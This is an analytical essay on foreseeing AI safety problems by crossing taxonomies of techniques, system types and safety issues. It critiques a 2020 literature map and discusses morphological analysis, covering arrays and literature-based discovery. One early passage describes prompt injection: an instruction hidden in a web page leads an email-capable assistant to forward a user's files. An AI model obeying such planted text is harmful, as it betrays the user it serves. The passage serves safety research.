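# Anticipating new AI safety problems from combinations of techniques and system types

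## Techniques, system types and safety issues

Many AI safety problems appear only when engineers take a technique that works acceptably in one type of system and build it into another. For example, an incorrect summary from a program that summarises documents does limited damage when a person reads it, but can do much more when a second program acts on it and nobody reads it. Anticipating these problems means working out which combinations are likely to cause them, and how, before anyone is harmed.

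Much of the vocabulary for this topic comes from a conference paper by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020). They observed that safety researchers usually study one risk under one familiar method and seldom say whether the risk would differ in another setting. They proposed describing AI systems by the techniques they use and the type of system that results, and checking both against a list of known safety issues.

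### What counts as AI safety

Researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define it broadly, including both accidents, from unpredictable behaviour to negligent use, and deliberate harm, such as malicious use or attacks with inputs meant to make a system fail. A year earlier, four of the same authors, including Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, used a narrower definition in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*. It covered failures of design, specification or behaviour, but not the malicious or careless use of a system that functions correctly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also limits AI safety to settings without an adversary.

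Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the simplest boundary, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would probably agree if asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice people often think of AI safety more narrowly, as concerned with catastrophes from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering, and so treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

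The wide definition is more useful for anticipating new combinations, because one weakness can allow both accidents and attacks. For example, if an assistant reads web pages and can send email, an attacker may hide an instruction in a page telling it to forward the user's files. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The assistant may also mistake an ordinary sentence on a harmless page for an instruction and forward the files with no attacker involved. Anyone who counted only accidents would miss the first case, although the same fix might well work for both.

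### Techniques

A technique is a method for building or running an AI system. Many of today's techniques operate on a language model, an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to produce, translate or summarise language. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make and extend such models. In pre-training, the model learns broad patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning trains it further on additional data, to suit it to a particular task or make it more useful in general. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. These rewards and penalties can be based on human ratings or, for mathematics and code, on an automatic check of the answer.

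Other techniques operate while people are using the system. With retrieval, software fetches web pages or records from a company database and passes them to the model, which can then use facts missing from its training data. Tool use lets the model operate other software, such as a browser or a file system. Programmers call the connecting code scaffolding.

A model is one component of an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. The distinction matters for safety because the rest of the system may change while the model stays the same.

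### System types

A system type is a kind of AI system described by what it does and how it connects to its surroundings, regardless of the techniques used to build it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call it an "artefact" and characterise each type by its interface with the world (such as sensors and actuators, or language), by whether it interacts with its surroundings or only returns an output for each input, and by whether it is located in one place, distributed over many units or coupled to another system.

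In this scheme, an agent is a single centralised system that perceives and acts interactively. A swarm, such as a group of drones, also perceives and acts interactively, but it consists of many units that cooperate or compete. An estimator, such as a face-recognition system, turns an input into an estimate. An optimiser looks for the best arrangement under constraints, for example when scheduling trains. An extender, such as a memory assistant for people with dementia, regularly adds to another system's capabilities or makes up for what that system lacks.

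The meaning of "agent" has narrowed since 2020, when the word covered robotic cleaners and video-game characters. In current reports it usually means a system, most often a language model with tools and memory, that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight.

It helps to distinguish techniques from system types because AI researchers had long used the word "paradigm" for both. They would contrast deep learning with genetic algorithms, which are techniques, but also expert systems with agents, which are types of system. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare AI safety to program correctness, which is hard to discuss without saying what sort of language the program is written in. Declarative languages, for example, favour data that a program cannot change after creating it, so certain errors that are common in imperative languages seldom arise.

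### Safety issues, hazards and taxonomies

A safety issue is a kind of problem that can recur across many systems. Examples include interpretability, which is whether people can understand why a system produced a given output; confinement, which means keeping a system inside the limits its operators set; and reward problems, in which a system collects its reward without doing the job its designers intended. Subfields often use different names for these issues. Machine learning researchers speak of distributional shift when a system meets data unlike those it learned from, while knowledge representation researchers speak of belief revision when a system has to correct what it has stored. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues put both under "problem shift" because in each case a system must adapt to a new context.

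A hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm when surrounding conditions are unfavourable. A moving car whose software has failed to detect a pedestrian is in such a state, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on where the pedestrian walks next. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. The narrower sense is more useful for a system that nobody has built yet, because a designer can ask which states the system could enter long before there are any events to record. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

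A taxonomy is an ordered set of categories. A researcher with taxonomies of techniques, system types and safety issues can combine them in a grid and check, for each cell, whether the issue arises with that technique and system type, and in what form.

### Why the pairing matters

A classifier is a system that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants who are likely or unlikely to repay. Its builders might use a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, such as whether the applicant earns more than a certain sum or has missed a payment in the past year. Someone who doubts a decision can follow the branches to find the reason for it. The builders might instead use a deep neural network, which passes the data through many layers of simple connected units that turn it step by step into more abstract features. Training sets the strengths of the connections, and a loan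 officer couldn't find a reason to check by looking at any single one of them.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that interpretability is likely to be a safety problem for a classifier that uses a deep network, but much less of one for a classifier that uses a simple decision tree. The two classifiers are the same type of system and do the same job, so they differ only in technique.

Their wording requires the tree to be simple and its conditions to refer to the original attributes, a qualification that is easy to miss. A tree with thousands of branches is readable only in principle, and if its conditions refer to features that a neural network has computed, most of the obscurity returns. A safety issue therefore depends on fairly exact details of the combination, which the general claim that decision trees are interpretable leaves out.

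The safety problems of automated cars depend on the system type. A car that assists its driver is an extender. It can warn of a collision or brake, but the driver remains in charge, and it becomes dangerous when the driver trusts it too much or reacts too late. A car that replaces the driver is an agent. Nobody is ready to take over, so it must handle every situation on the road, including those its designers didn't anticipate. The Eureka Prometheus Project of the 1980s and 1990s concentrated on driver assistance and communication between vehicles. Later initiatives pursued full autonomy, which widened the safety concerns. Techniques also changed over this period. As computer vision improved, cameras could replace more limited sensors, which exposed cars to the weaknesses of machine perception.

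People can also mistake one system type for another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some accidents before 2020 happened because the public regarded cars as agents when they were only extenders, a confusion that terms such as "auto-pilot" encouraged. They attribute other incidents to the technique, because object recognition failed to detect a person or an obstacle in a rare situation. Someone who treats the whole traffic system as a swarm of interacting vehicles will look for other risks, such as a wave of braking that no single car has caused.

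Language models now show the same contrast on a larger scale. An error in a chat misleads a reader, who may still check it, while an agent's error can delete a file or place an order before anyone looks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ability to act as the essential difference between agents and earlier generative models, and attributes distinct risks to agents' direct effects on their environment and on the systems they connect to.

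The range of tasks a system performs may also affect its safety. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, contrasts a translation program that does one task with a home assistant that takes on more and more of daily life. The project treats it as an open question whether more general systems are also riskier.

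The setting that researchers study can look only slightly different from the setting where engineers will use a technique. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues noted in their earlier survey that most safety research on reinforcement learning assumes that the system and its environment take turns, with nothing happening between the system's action and the environment's response. With a robot, information and actions can flow at any moment and in either direction, so a safety result for the turn-taking case may not carry over.

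### Two errors

People who try to foresee safety problems can still take them up too late, after a system is in wide use. By then, products depend on its design, and fixing it costs more than choosing a different design at the start would have. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues saw signs of this in the literature, where safety work on a technique or system type trailed its popularity by roughly five years. They remark that people in engineering more often consider safety from the outset.

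The opposite error is to spend effort on problems that never arise, or that arise in another form. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that a person hardly notices but that make a neural network misclassify it. Many papers proposed defences, but the attacks require contrived circumstances and strong assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply remove the sign. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grant that such examples show how brittle the networks are, but doubt that we can learn much from them about real-world risk. Meanwhile, researchers neglected attacks that didn't fit the usual assumption that a network handles each input separately, such as those that use earlier video frames to disturb later ones.

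Six years later, that verdict needs some adjustment. Attackers now commonly use crafted inputs against language models, through prompt injection and through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. They can write these in plain language, without altering pixels. The problem did arise, but in a different kind of system and in a form that the image defences weren't designed for. The earlier work was still useful because it taught the field to expect an adversary, but much of its detail concerned the wrong combination of technique and system type.

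Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Researchers who wait for firm evidence will seldom pursue a problem that isn't real, but they will often be late. Bengio and colleagues describe the same dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concluded that safety research should anticipate more "while at the same time avoiding being too speculative", citing the 2016 research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A conjectured problem is one proposed for a combination before anyone has observed it. It is speculative when important steps between the present and the harm lack support from evidence or accepted theory. The researchers suggested starting with links between techniques, system types and safety issues that nobody had yet made, and recommended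 that each safety paper state which of these it covers and which it leaves out. They gave no procedure for getting from a missing link to a credible warning, and no test for when a conjecture is too speculative.

In rough outline, researchers would anticipate new safety problems by mapping techniques and system types against known safety issues and looking for gaps. They would use the gaps to generate untried combinations and trace how each could cause harm. They would test each conjecture unless they judged it too speculative to pursue. Developers and governments would then decide when to act, often before the evidence is complete, and funders would use the taxonomies to set priorities for further research.

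## The 2020 map of safety research

To help identify combinations that nobody has studied, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried to find out which ones researchers had already covered. They listed techniques, system types and safety issues, searched an archive of AI documents for each, and counted how often they appeared in the same papers. They base their charge that safety research is reactive on these counts, along with most of their suggestions about neglected topics.

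### The documents

The archive, AI Topics, belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. A program automatically fills it with news, blog entries, conference papers and journal articles. The researchers gathered about 111,000 documents dating from 1970 to 2017, of which about 11,000 were research papers and most of the others media reports. The research category is loosely defined and includes magazines such as *New Scientist* as well as AAAI's own conferences, the AI section of the preprint server arXiv, *Nature* and *Science*. The media reports come mostly from the last two or three years, so only the research papers can show how interests changed over the decades.

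The researchers then picked out the documents that matched a list of more than 100 safety-related terms. About 21,000 matched, including about 1,500 research papers. That is roughly one research paper in seven, which is surprisingly high given that few people in those decades would have said they worked on AI safety. The share is probably so high because the list includes broad terms such as "reliability problems", which could appear in almost any branch of engineering.

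A narrower filter could have produced quite a different map. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares two ways of classifying the same 4,317 papers on AI safety, ethics and explainability. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, only 27.3% counted as safety under the other, stricter scheme. Most of the rest fell under reliability or general machine learning.

### Three lists

To classify techniques, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grouped keywords from two earlier studies of the AI literature into 14 categories. These include neural networks, reinforcement learning, evolutionary methods such as genetic algorithms, and knowledge representation and reasoning, in which a program stores facts and rules and draws conclusions from them. The researchers let categories overlap because real systems mix techniques, and they split machine learning into several categories because it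 had grown so large.

For the system types, they wanted categories that would be more stable over time and less tied to particular techniques and applications. A group of researchers from several disciplines drew these up by a procedure based on the Delphi method, in which experts first answer independently and then revise their answers over several rounds. Each member proposed a list of distinct kinds of AI system, with examples. The types were to overlap as little as possible and to say nothing about how a system worked inside. When the lists had converged, the group clustered them into ten types. Besides agents, swarms, estimators, optimisers and extenders, these are:

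- dialoguers, which hold a conversation, such as a virtual tutor;
- providers, which wait for requests and answer them, such as a translation service;
- extractors, which search a body of knowledge, such as an expert system or a search engine;
- creators, which make new things, such as a program that generates faces;
- organisms, which live off their surroundings and reproduce, such as a computer worm.

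The descriptions of these types draw on a survey of safety-relevant characteristics that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in 2019. Some characteristics are internal to a system. For example, a system that runs longer without a reset has more time to drift from its design. Others concern what the environment can do to the system, such as whether an operator can stop it, or whether it can reach the mechanism that computes its reward. A third group concerns what the system can do to its environment, for instance through a robotic hand or a car's steering. The survey also covers many characteristics whose importance for safety was less certain, including whether a system has a model of the world and whether it keeps changing after testing. According to the survey, a modification just before deployment can make all earlier validation worthless.

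The ten types leave out most of the characteristics that the 2019 survey had linked to safety. They don't distinguish a system that resets every night from one that runs for years, or one that an operator can interrupt from one that nobody can. Two cleaning robots could therefore both count as agents yet differ in these respects.

The last list contains 22 safety issues. Earlier schemes were too coarse for this purpose (one had only three categories), so the researchers collected key terms from surveys, blogs and events on AI safety and grouped those that described the same sort of problem. "Safe exploration and side effects" covers damage a system does while trying things out or as a by-product of pursuing its goal. "Scalable supervision" covers the difficulty of giving a system enough human feedback when feedback is costly or rare. "Dependency" covers the effects of relying too much on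 a system, such as losing a skill. The list also covers the politics of AI, with an entry for AI races and monopolies.

### Counting pairs

Each category had a set of terms, which the researchers searched for in papers' titles, abstracts and other metadata. A paper that mentioned "Q-learning", a method of reinforcement learning, and "reward corruption" would add one to the count for reinforcement learning and reward problems. If it also mentioned a robotic cleaner, it would add one to the count for agents and reward problems. The researchers used research papers from 2010 to 2018 to draw two circular diagrams, one linking techniques to issues and the other linking system types to issues. A wider band between two categories meant that more papers mentioned both.

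The method takes little effort and covers many papers, but a shared mention is weak evidence that a paper studies one thing in relation to the other. The terms can also be misleading. "Inconsistency" is one of the examples given for privacy and integrity, but in knowledge representation it usually means that stored statements contradict each other, which need not involve privacy. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues noticed a similar effect with "problem shift", the issue of adapting to a new context. It was associated largely with knowledge representation, although it should matter for many techniques. They suspected that this was because the term "belief revision" is common in that subfield.

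### A lag of about five years

To see whether safety research kept up with the rest of AI, the researchers tracked each technique and system type over time, comparing its share of all research papers with its share of safety papers. In four cases, the share of safety papers rose or peaked later.

| Technique or system type | Prominent in AI research | Prominent in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | mid-1980s | early 1990s |
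| Planning and scheduling | late 1990s | a few years later |
| Extractors, such as expert systems | late 1980s | early 1990s |
| Agents | late 1990s | early 2000s |

From these cases they estimated a delay of about five years, and concluded that researchers consider safety only once a technique or system type has been prominent for some time. They also found that safety papers concentrated even more heavily than AI research in general on whatever was dominant. Extractors accounted for about half of the mentions in AI research in the late 1980s, and for more than three quarters of those in safety papers a few years later.

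The five-year estimate is rough. The researchers read the dates off curves smoothed with a moving average, which blurs peaks, and they gave no margin of error. All four cases also date from before about 2005. The 1,500 safety papers span 48 years, an average of about 31 a year, and the early years probably had far fewer, so a handful of papers could have shifted a peak. The researchers acknowledge that the small sample may explain why the safety curves swing so widely.

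Even if the delay is real, it need not mean neglect. Engineers may start to write about reliability when a technique leaves the laboratory and customers begin to depend on it. Safety work that trails research by five years could then still keep pace with deployment. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues come close to this point when they say that widespread use matters more for safety than the number of researchers working on something. It would be more useful to know whether the safety work came before the first serious harm, but a count of papers doesn't measure harm.

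We also can't infer much about the delay today from four cases from the age of expert systems, and it may well be shorter. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey on agents that keep changing themselves, draws on 683 papers, of which 577 date from 2023 or later. Safety papers on a new kind of system can evidently accumulate within a few years. Measuring the delay would also require dating when such agents became prominent and counting their papers in the same way.

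### The gaps

The pair counts were very uneven. Reliability and robustness came up far more often than any other issue, followed by trust and transparency, privacy, and problem shift. These general issues had links to many techniques. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues saw openings for new research mostly among the more specific issues, which had links to few techniques.

| Where the map looked thin | What the count found | What the researchers made of it |
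|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with safe exploration and side effects | No link | Surprising, and an important gap unless the archive is at fault |
| Reinforcement learning with problem shift | A very weak link | Surprising for the same reason |
| Scalable supervision, and specification and value alignment | Links to reinforcement learning only | The less prominent issues need study across more techniques |
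| Adversarial attacks | Links to neural networks only | The same |
| Probabilistic and evolutionary methods | Little on any safety issue | Too little literature |
| System types other than agents | A narrower range of issues than for agents | More research may be worthwhile |
| Confinement | Strong links to optimisers, organisms and extractors | Consider dialoguers, estimators, providers and extenders too |

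The suggestion about confinement is the most interesting because the researchers went beyond the count to reach it. They used the thin band in the diagram to decide where to look, then asked what confinement would mean for a system that talks to people. People naturally picture optimisers, organisms and extractors inside a box, so it is easy to ask whether they might get out. A dialogue system has no obvious box, but it too might learn to behave in ways that go beyond its original specification, and the researchers proposed treating that as a confinement problem.

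They also accepted that some gaps are harmless. They found no link between reinforcement learning and privacy, and thought this reasonable because reinforcement learning rarely used personal data. That was fair for game-playing programs and robots, but it is a less safe assumption for a language model whose rewards depend on people's ratings of its conversations, since those conversations may contain personal details. A safety problem that has little to do with a technique in one type of system can start to matter when engineers use the technique in another.

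### Was the gap in reinforcement learning real?

Reinforcement learning depends on trial and error, so researchers have worried about the damage a system can do while it learns. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) sorts methods into two main branches, one of which covers ways to make exploration safer. One such method gives the system a teacher's knowledge at the start, so that it spends less time on random and possibly damaging actions. Another has the system learn from recorded demonstrations, which researchers used to avoid crashing model helicopters. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández tested their own algorithm on tasks that included parking a car and hovering a helicopter.

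The archive is one reason the count could have missed this work. The survey appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and the earlier paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and neither journal is among the sources that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treated as research. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three larger databases, Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, and refined each query until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant. The five journals in which they found most technical safety papers, led by *Expert Systems with Applications*, are also missing from the AI Topics research sources, although some of their papers may have entered the archive as preprints. Safe exploration was a small but growing topic in their results.

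Their figures also cast doubt on another supposed gap, the near-absence of safety research on evolutionary methods. "Genetic algorithms" appeared as a keyword on 738 of the documents they found. Many of those papers may have used a genetic algorithm only as a tool, but there are enough of them that nobody should accept the gap without reading some.

The other reason is vocabulary. The other main branch of García and Fernández's survey covers methods that change what the system maximises. In one of their examples, policy A earns slightly more than policy B on average, about 311 points against 310, but A's return can fall to 44 in the worst case, while B's stays at 310. A system that maximises only the average will choose A, and one that guards against the worst case will choose B. Such work is plainly about safety, but a paper on it could easily omit "unsafe exploration" and "negative side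 effects", two of the example terms printed for this issue.

Later reviews support the same conclusion. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) covers 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers selected from searches that ended in November 2023. Safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters in its map of which words appeared together, and unsafe exploration was one of the eight kinds of risk it identified. Many of these papers came after the 2020 map, so they can't establish what research existed in 2018. The 2015 survey shows that the research already existed by then, so the gap was in the archive or the search terms.

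Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledged that AI Topics might not capture the places where researchers publish on safe reinforcement learning. Their 2019 survey gave another reason to doubt the empty cell, since it reported a growing concern that safety research concentrated too much on reinforcement learning. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) later observed that most approaches to AI safety assume reinforcement learning. Perhaps reinforcement learning was prominent among safety specialists but rare in the safety-related papers of a general AI archive. In any case, it would have been a mistake to read the empty cell as an unstudied field, because safe reinforcement learning already had a long survey.

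A software error can leave out relevant papers, just as a missing journal can. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) also looked for categories without papers. They disclosed that problems with their code had wrongly excluded some relevant papers from an earlier version.

### How many papers chance would predict

Even with a complete archive and perfect search terms, an empty cell may mean nothing, because two rare things seldom occur together. Suppose that 1,500 papers deal with safety, that 150 of them mention a certain technique, and that 100 mention a certain issue. (These numbers are invented.) The technique appears in a tenth of all the papers. If technique and issue had nothing to do with each other, it should also appear in about a tenth of the papers on the issue, which makes 10. In general:

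expected joint papers = (papers on the technique × papers on the issue) ÷ all papers

If a survey then finds no joint papers, something must be keeping the two from being studied together. For two unrelated items, the number of joint cases approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. *Characterization and reduction of variability in selection based on effect-size* (2016) derives this for pairs of diseases. The chance of finding none is then e to the power of minus the expected number. With 10 expected papers, that chance is less than 1 in 20,000.

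If only 15 papers mention the technique and 20 mention the issue, the expected number that mention both falls to 0.2, and the chance that none do rises to about 82%. This cell would usually be empty even if researchers had chosen their topics at random.

New techniques and little-known issues are the most interesting places to look for new problems, but a count of zero is least informative there. The map has 528 pairs, 308 of techniques with issues and 220 of system types with issues, and many of the less prominent pairs could be empty simply because the technique, system type or issue is rarely mentioned. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reported raw counts without a baseline. They also reported finding few mentions of any safety issue in connection with reinforcement learning, so the expected count for reinforcement learning and safe exploration may have been small.

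Wide bands, like missing ones, need to be compared with what chance would produce. If 600 of the 1,500 papers mentioned agents, and 30 papers mentioned a particular safety issue, an average of 12 papers would mention both by chance. For a system type mentioned in only 30 papers, the average overlap would be 0.6. Agents would then seem to raise more kinds of safety issue than any other system type because people write about them more. The researchers note that agents are more prominent in general, but the diagram doesn't show how much of the pattern this explains.

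Specialists in mapping scientific literature have long corrected for this. Van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to normalize cooccurrence data?*, compared several measures and recommended the association strength, which is proportional to the observed number of joint papers divided by the number expected by chance. This works well for comparing links of different sizes but not for comparing empty cells, where the result is zero whether the expected number is 10 or 0.2. For those, one has to look at the expected number itself.

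### Pairs and whole combinations

The map also omits combinations of a particular technique and a particular system type, which matter most for anticipating new problems. For example, a classifier built with a deep network is harder to interpret than one built with a simple decision tree. One of the two diagrams links interpretability to techniques and the other links it to system types, but neither can show a technique and a system type together. The map could therefore show many papers on manipulation by language-processing systems and many on manipulation by agents, even if no paper covered agents that work through language.

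Counting papers by technique, system type and issue at once would have spread 1,500 papers over 3,080 combinations (14 techniques, 10 system types and 22 issues), or about one paper for every two combinations. Nearly every combination would have had few or no papers, so nearly all the zeros would have been uninformative.

No later study appears to have repeated the count by technique and system type. The closest is *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which maps 3,550 papers and compares AI safety with AI ethics by the risks and remedies each field discusses. It describes safety research as mainly anticipatory, whereas Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had called it reactive. Part of the difference must come from the choice of papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took most of their safety papers from laboratories, institutes and individuals known for safety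 work, and many of those organizations exist to think ahead. Researchers can also anticipate the dangers of more capable AI in general and still overlook what happens when engineers put a familiar technique into an unfamiliar system.

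## Generating candidate combinations

The lists behind the 2020 map yield 3,080 triples of a technique, a system type and a safety issue. A computer can list them immediately, but a researcher spending half an hour on each would need about nine months, and most of the triples would be meaningless or harmless. So it helps to shorten the list, or to build a different one from published papers or past incidents.

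### Morphological analysis

Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at Caltech, developed morphological analysis in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) covers its later uses, from engineering design to policy. The analyst lists the possible values of several dimensions of a problem, then tries to find out which configurations could exist, where a configuration is a combination of one value from each dimension.

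There are too many possible combinations to examine individually. Ritchey (2022) points out in *General Morphological Analysis* that seven dimensions with six values each already give 279,936 configurations. Cross-consistency assessment reduces this number by having a working group judge whether each pair of values from different dimensions can coexist. Ruling out a pair eliminates every configuration that contains it. In this example, the group has only 756 pairs to judge. Ritchey reports that the procedure can remove 90% or even 99% of configurations.

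With the 2020 lists, the group would have to judge 668 pairs: the 528 in the 2020 map and 140 that combine a technique with a system type. This is a modest reduction from 3,080 triples, but the reduction grows with each new dimension. Suppose the group added eight affordances (things a system's setting lets it do, such as send email or run code), four levels of human oversight and three lengths of time between resets. There would then be 295,680 configurations but only 1,426 pairs. The 2020 system types ignore both oversight and resets, so those two dimensions would be worth adding.

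Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes three grounds for ruling out a pair. The first is logical, when the two contradict each other. For example, a Swedish bomb-shelter programme couldn't build only in the largest cities and also give everyone the same quality of shelter. The second is empirical, as when a disaster plan relies on preventing earthquakes. The third is normative. Swedish fire chiefs thought it was possible but bad policy to give rescue services specialised equipment without the training to use it.

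When searching for hazards, logical contradiction is the only safe reason to rule out a combination. A system that never changes after release can't modify itself, and no discovery will change that. Empirical judgements can go out of date. In 2018, a careful group might have ruled out the pairing of reinforcement learning with privacy, which would have excluded every language model that learns from people's private conversations. Normative judgements are even less safe. An organisation planning its own future can rule out a design it would never approve, but people looking for hazards have to keep it because someone else may build it.

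Ritchey also uses a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely, and a "wild card" flag for those that depend on emerging technology. A group looking for hazards should probably use both generously and accept a longer list. Ritchey advises groups to write down the reason for each judgement immediately, because they will soon forget it. The record would also let a later group restore an excluded pair when the reason for excluding it no longer holds.

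The list will still be long. Ritchey notes that models of the distant future often keep a large share of their configurations, because analysts can confidently exclude so little. Even a cut of 99% would leave almost 3,000 of the 295,680 configurations. Some of these would still be impossible, because values that are compatible in pairs can be incompatible all together. The rest could exist, but nothing would show that they would harm anyone.

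### Covering every pair

Software testers have a similar problem. A device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible settings, has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions must occur together before a program fails. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the failure requires two conditions, so any set of tests that includes every pair of settings will expose the fault.

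They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one of these, which covered 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure required four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six. The Ariane 5 rocket disaster required only one condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's, which caused a numerical conversion to fail.

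The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but says this can't guarantee finding every defect. An earlier summary, NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

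The rule is useful because one test can cover many pairs at once. For the device with 20 inputs, one tool covered every pair of values in 180 tests. Testers call such a set a covering array, and it is easy to construct one for the 2020 lists. Number the techniques from 0 to 13, the system types from 0 to 9 and the issues from 0 to 21. For every technique *t* and issue *i*, choose the system type

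*s* = (*t* + *i*) mod 10

which is simply the last digit of *t* + *i*. This gives 14 × 22 = 308 triples, and they contain every pair:

- **Technique and issue.** The rule uses each of these pairs exactly once.
- **System type and issue.** Keep the issue fixed. As the technique runs from 0 to 9, the last digit takes all ten values, so the issue meets every system type.
- **Technique and system type.** Keep the technique fixed. As the issue runs from 0 to 9, the technique meets every system type in the same way.

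A list of 308 triples, a tenth of the total, covers all 668 pairs. No shorter list can, because there are 308 pairs of technique and issue and each triple contains only one of them.

Working through the list won't find every problem. In the order of the 2020 tables, reinforcement learning is technique 13, privacy is issue 13 and dialoguers are system type 3. The rule combines reinforcement learning and privacy with system type 6, organisms, so a researcher would consider a computer worm that learns by trial and error and exposes personal data. Other triples on the list combine reinforcement learning with dialoguers, or dialoguers with privacy. But the list omits the triple with all three, a dialogue system whose training rewards draw on private conversations, and a researcher thinking about the worm might never consider it.

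Covering pairs works for problems that depend on only two of the three categories, but it finds problems that depend on all three only by luck. A triple also can't be run like a program to see whether it fails. Someone has to think about each of the 308 triples and may overlook the danger in it.

Even if failures in ordinary software rarely involve many factors, two categories may not usually be enough here. The factors in the NIST studies are mostly inputs and operating conditions of a finished program, while techniques and system types are choices about what to build. Even for finished programs, Kuhn and colleagues limited their claim to variables with a few discrete values and to behaviour that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events.

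Learned systems often fail to meet these conditions. Images and sentences vary almost without limit, so testers must first divide continuous values into a finite number of groups, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. Two images in the same group can then get different results. The behaviour of an agent that works over many steps also depends on the order of events. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) criticises testing that covers only two-way interactions, because interactions in real systems typically involve many more inputs.

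Some evidence from learned systems is more encouraging. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, tested image and language classifiers on altered inputs, such as blurred or darkened pictures. If a classifier is right on 90% of blurred images and 80% of dark ones, and the two effects are independent, it should be right on 72% of images that are both blurred and dark (0.9 × 0.8). Arif and colleagues warn that testers can't assume independence. For example, a lane detector may work in fog and with motion blur separately, but fail when both occur together.

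They therefore ran tests with one and two alterations and trained a second model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four. The aggregate error was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier. In these five tasks, pairs contained most of the information about larger combinations. But this is true on average, and the method could still miss a rare combination that causes an accident. Classifiers also only return labels, so we can learn little from this result about agents that act.

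### Predicting new research links

In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that the findings needed for a discovery can be split between literatures whose authors don't read each other. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes, reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous, while papers on fish oil reported that the oil made blood less viscous. Swanson combined these findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment. His work founded the field of literature-based discovery, and researchers in other fields still build on it. For example, *Predicting New Concept-Object Associations in Astronomy by Mining the Literature* (2026) cites his "Undiscovered public knowledge".

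The same procedure could connect a technique to a danger. Suppose some papers found that training tutoring programs on users' approval makes them agree with users too readily, and others found that doctors make worse decisions when their software never contradicts them. A researcher who read both would have reason to worry about medical software trained on doctors' approval, even if nobody had studied it. The procedure fails when the two literatures use different words for the shared step, or when one of the findings is wrong.

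More recently, researchers have forecast links on a large scale. For *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022; journal version 2023), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers from 1992 to 2020. They linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both, which produced about 17.9 million links. They then took 10 million pairs that were unlinked in an earlier year and had programs rank them by how likely they were to be linked by 2021.

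The best methods reached an AUC of up to 0.93. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that became linked above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For pairs that would soon appear together in at least three papers, the AUC exceeded 0.995.

These scores make the resulting list seem more accurate than it would be, because only about 1–3% of the pairs became linked. Suppose 2% of the 10 million pairs, or 200,000, became linked. A hypothetical cut-off that caught 80% of them and wrongly included 10% of the others, which is realistic for an AUC of 0.93, would select 160,000 correct pairs and 980,000 wrong ones, so only about one in seven selected pairs would be correct.

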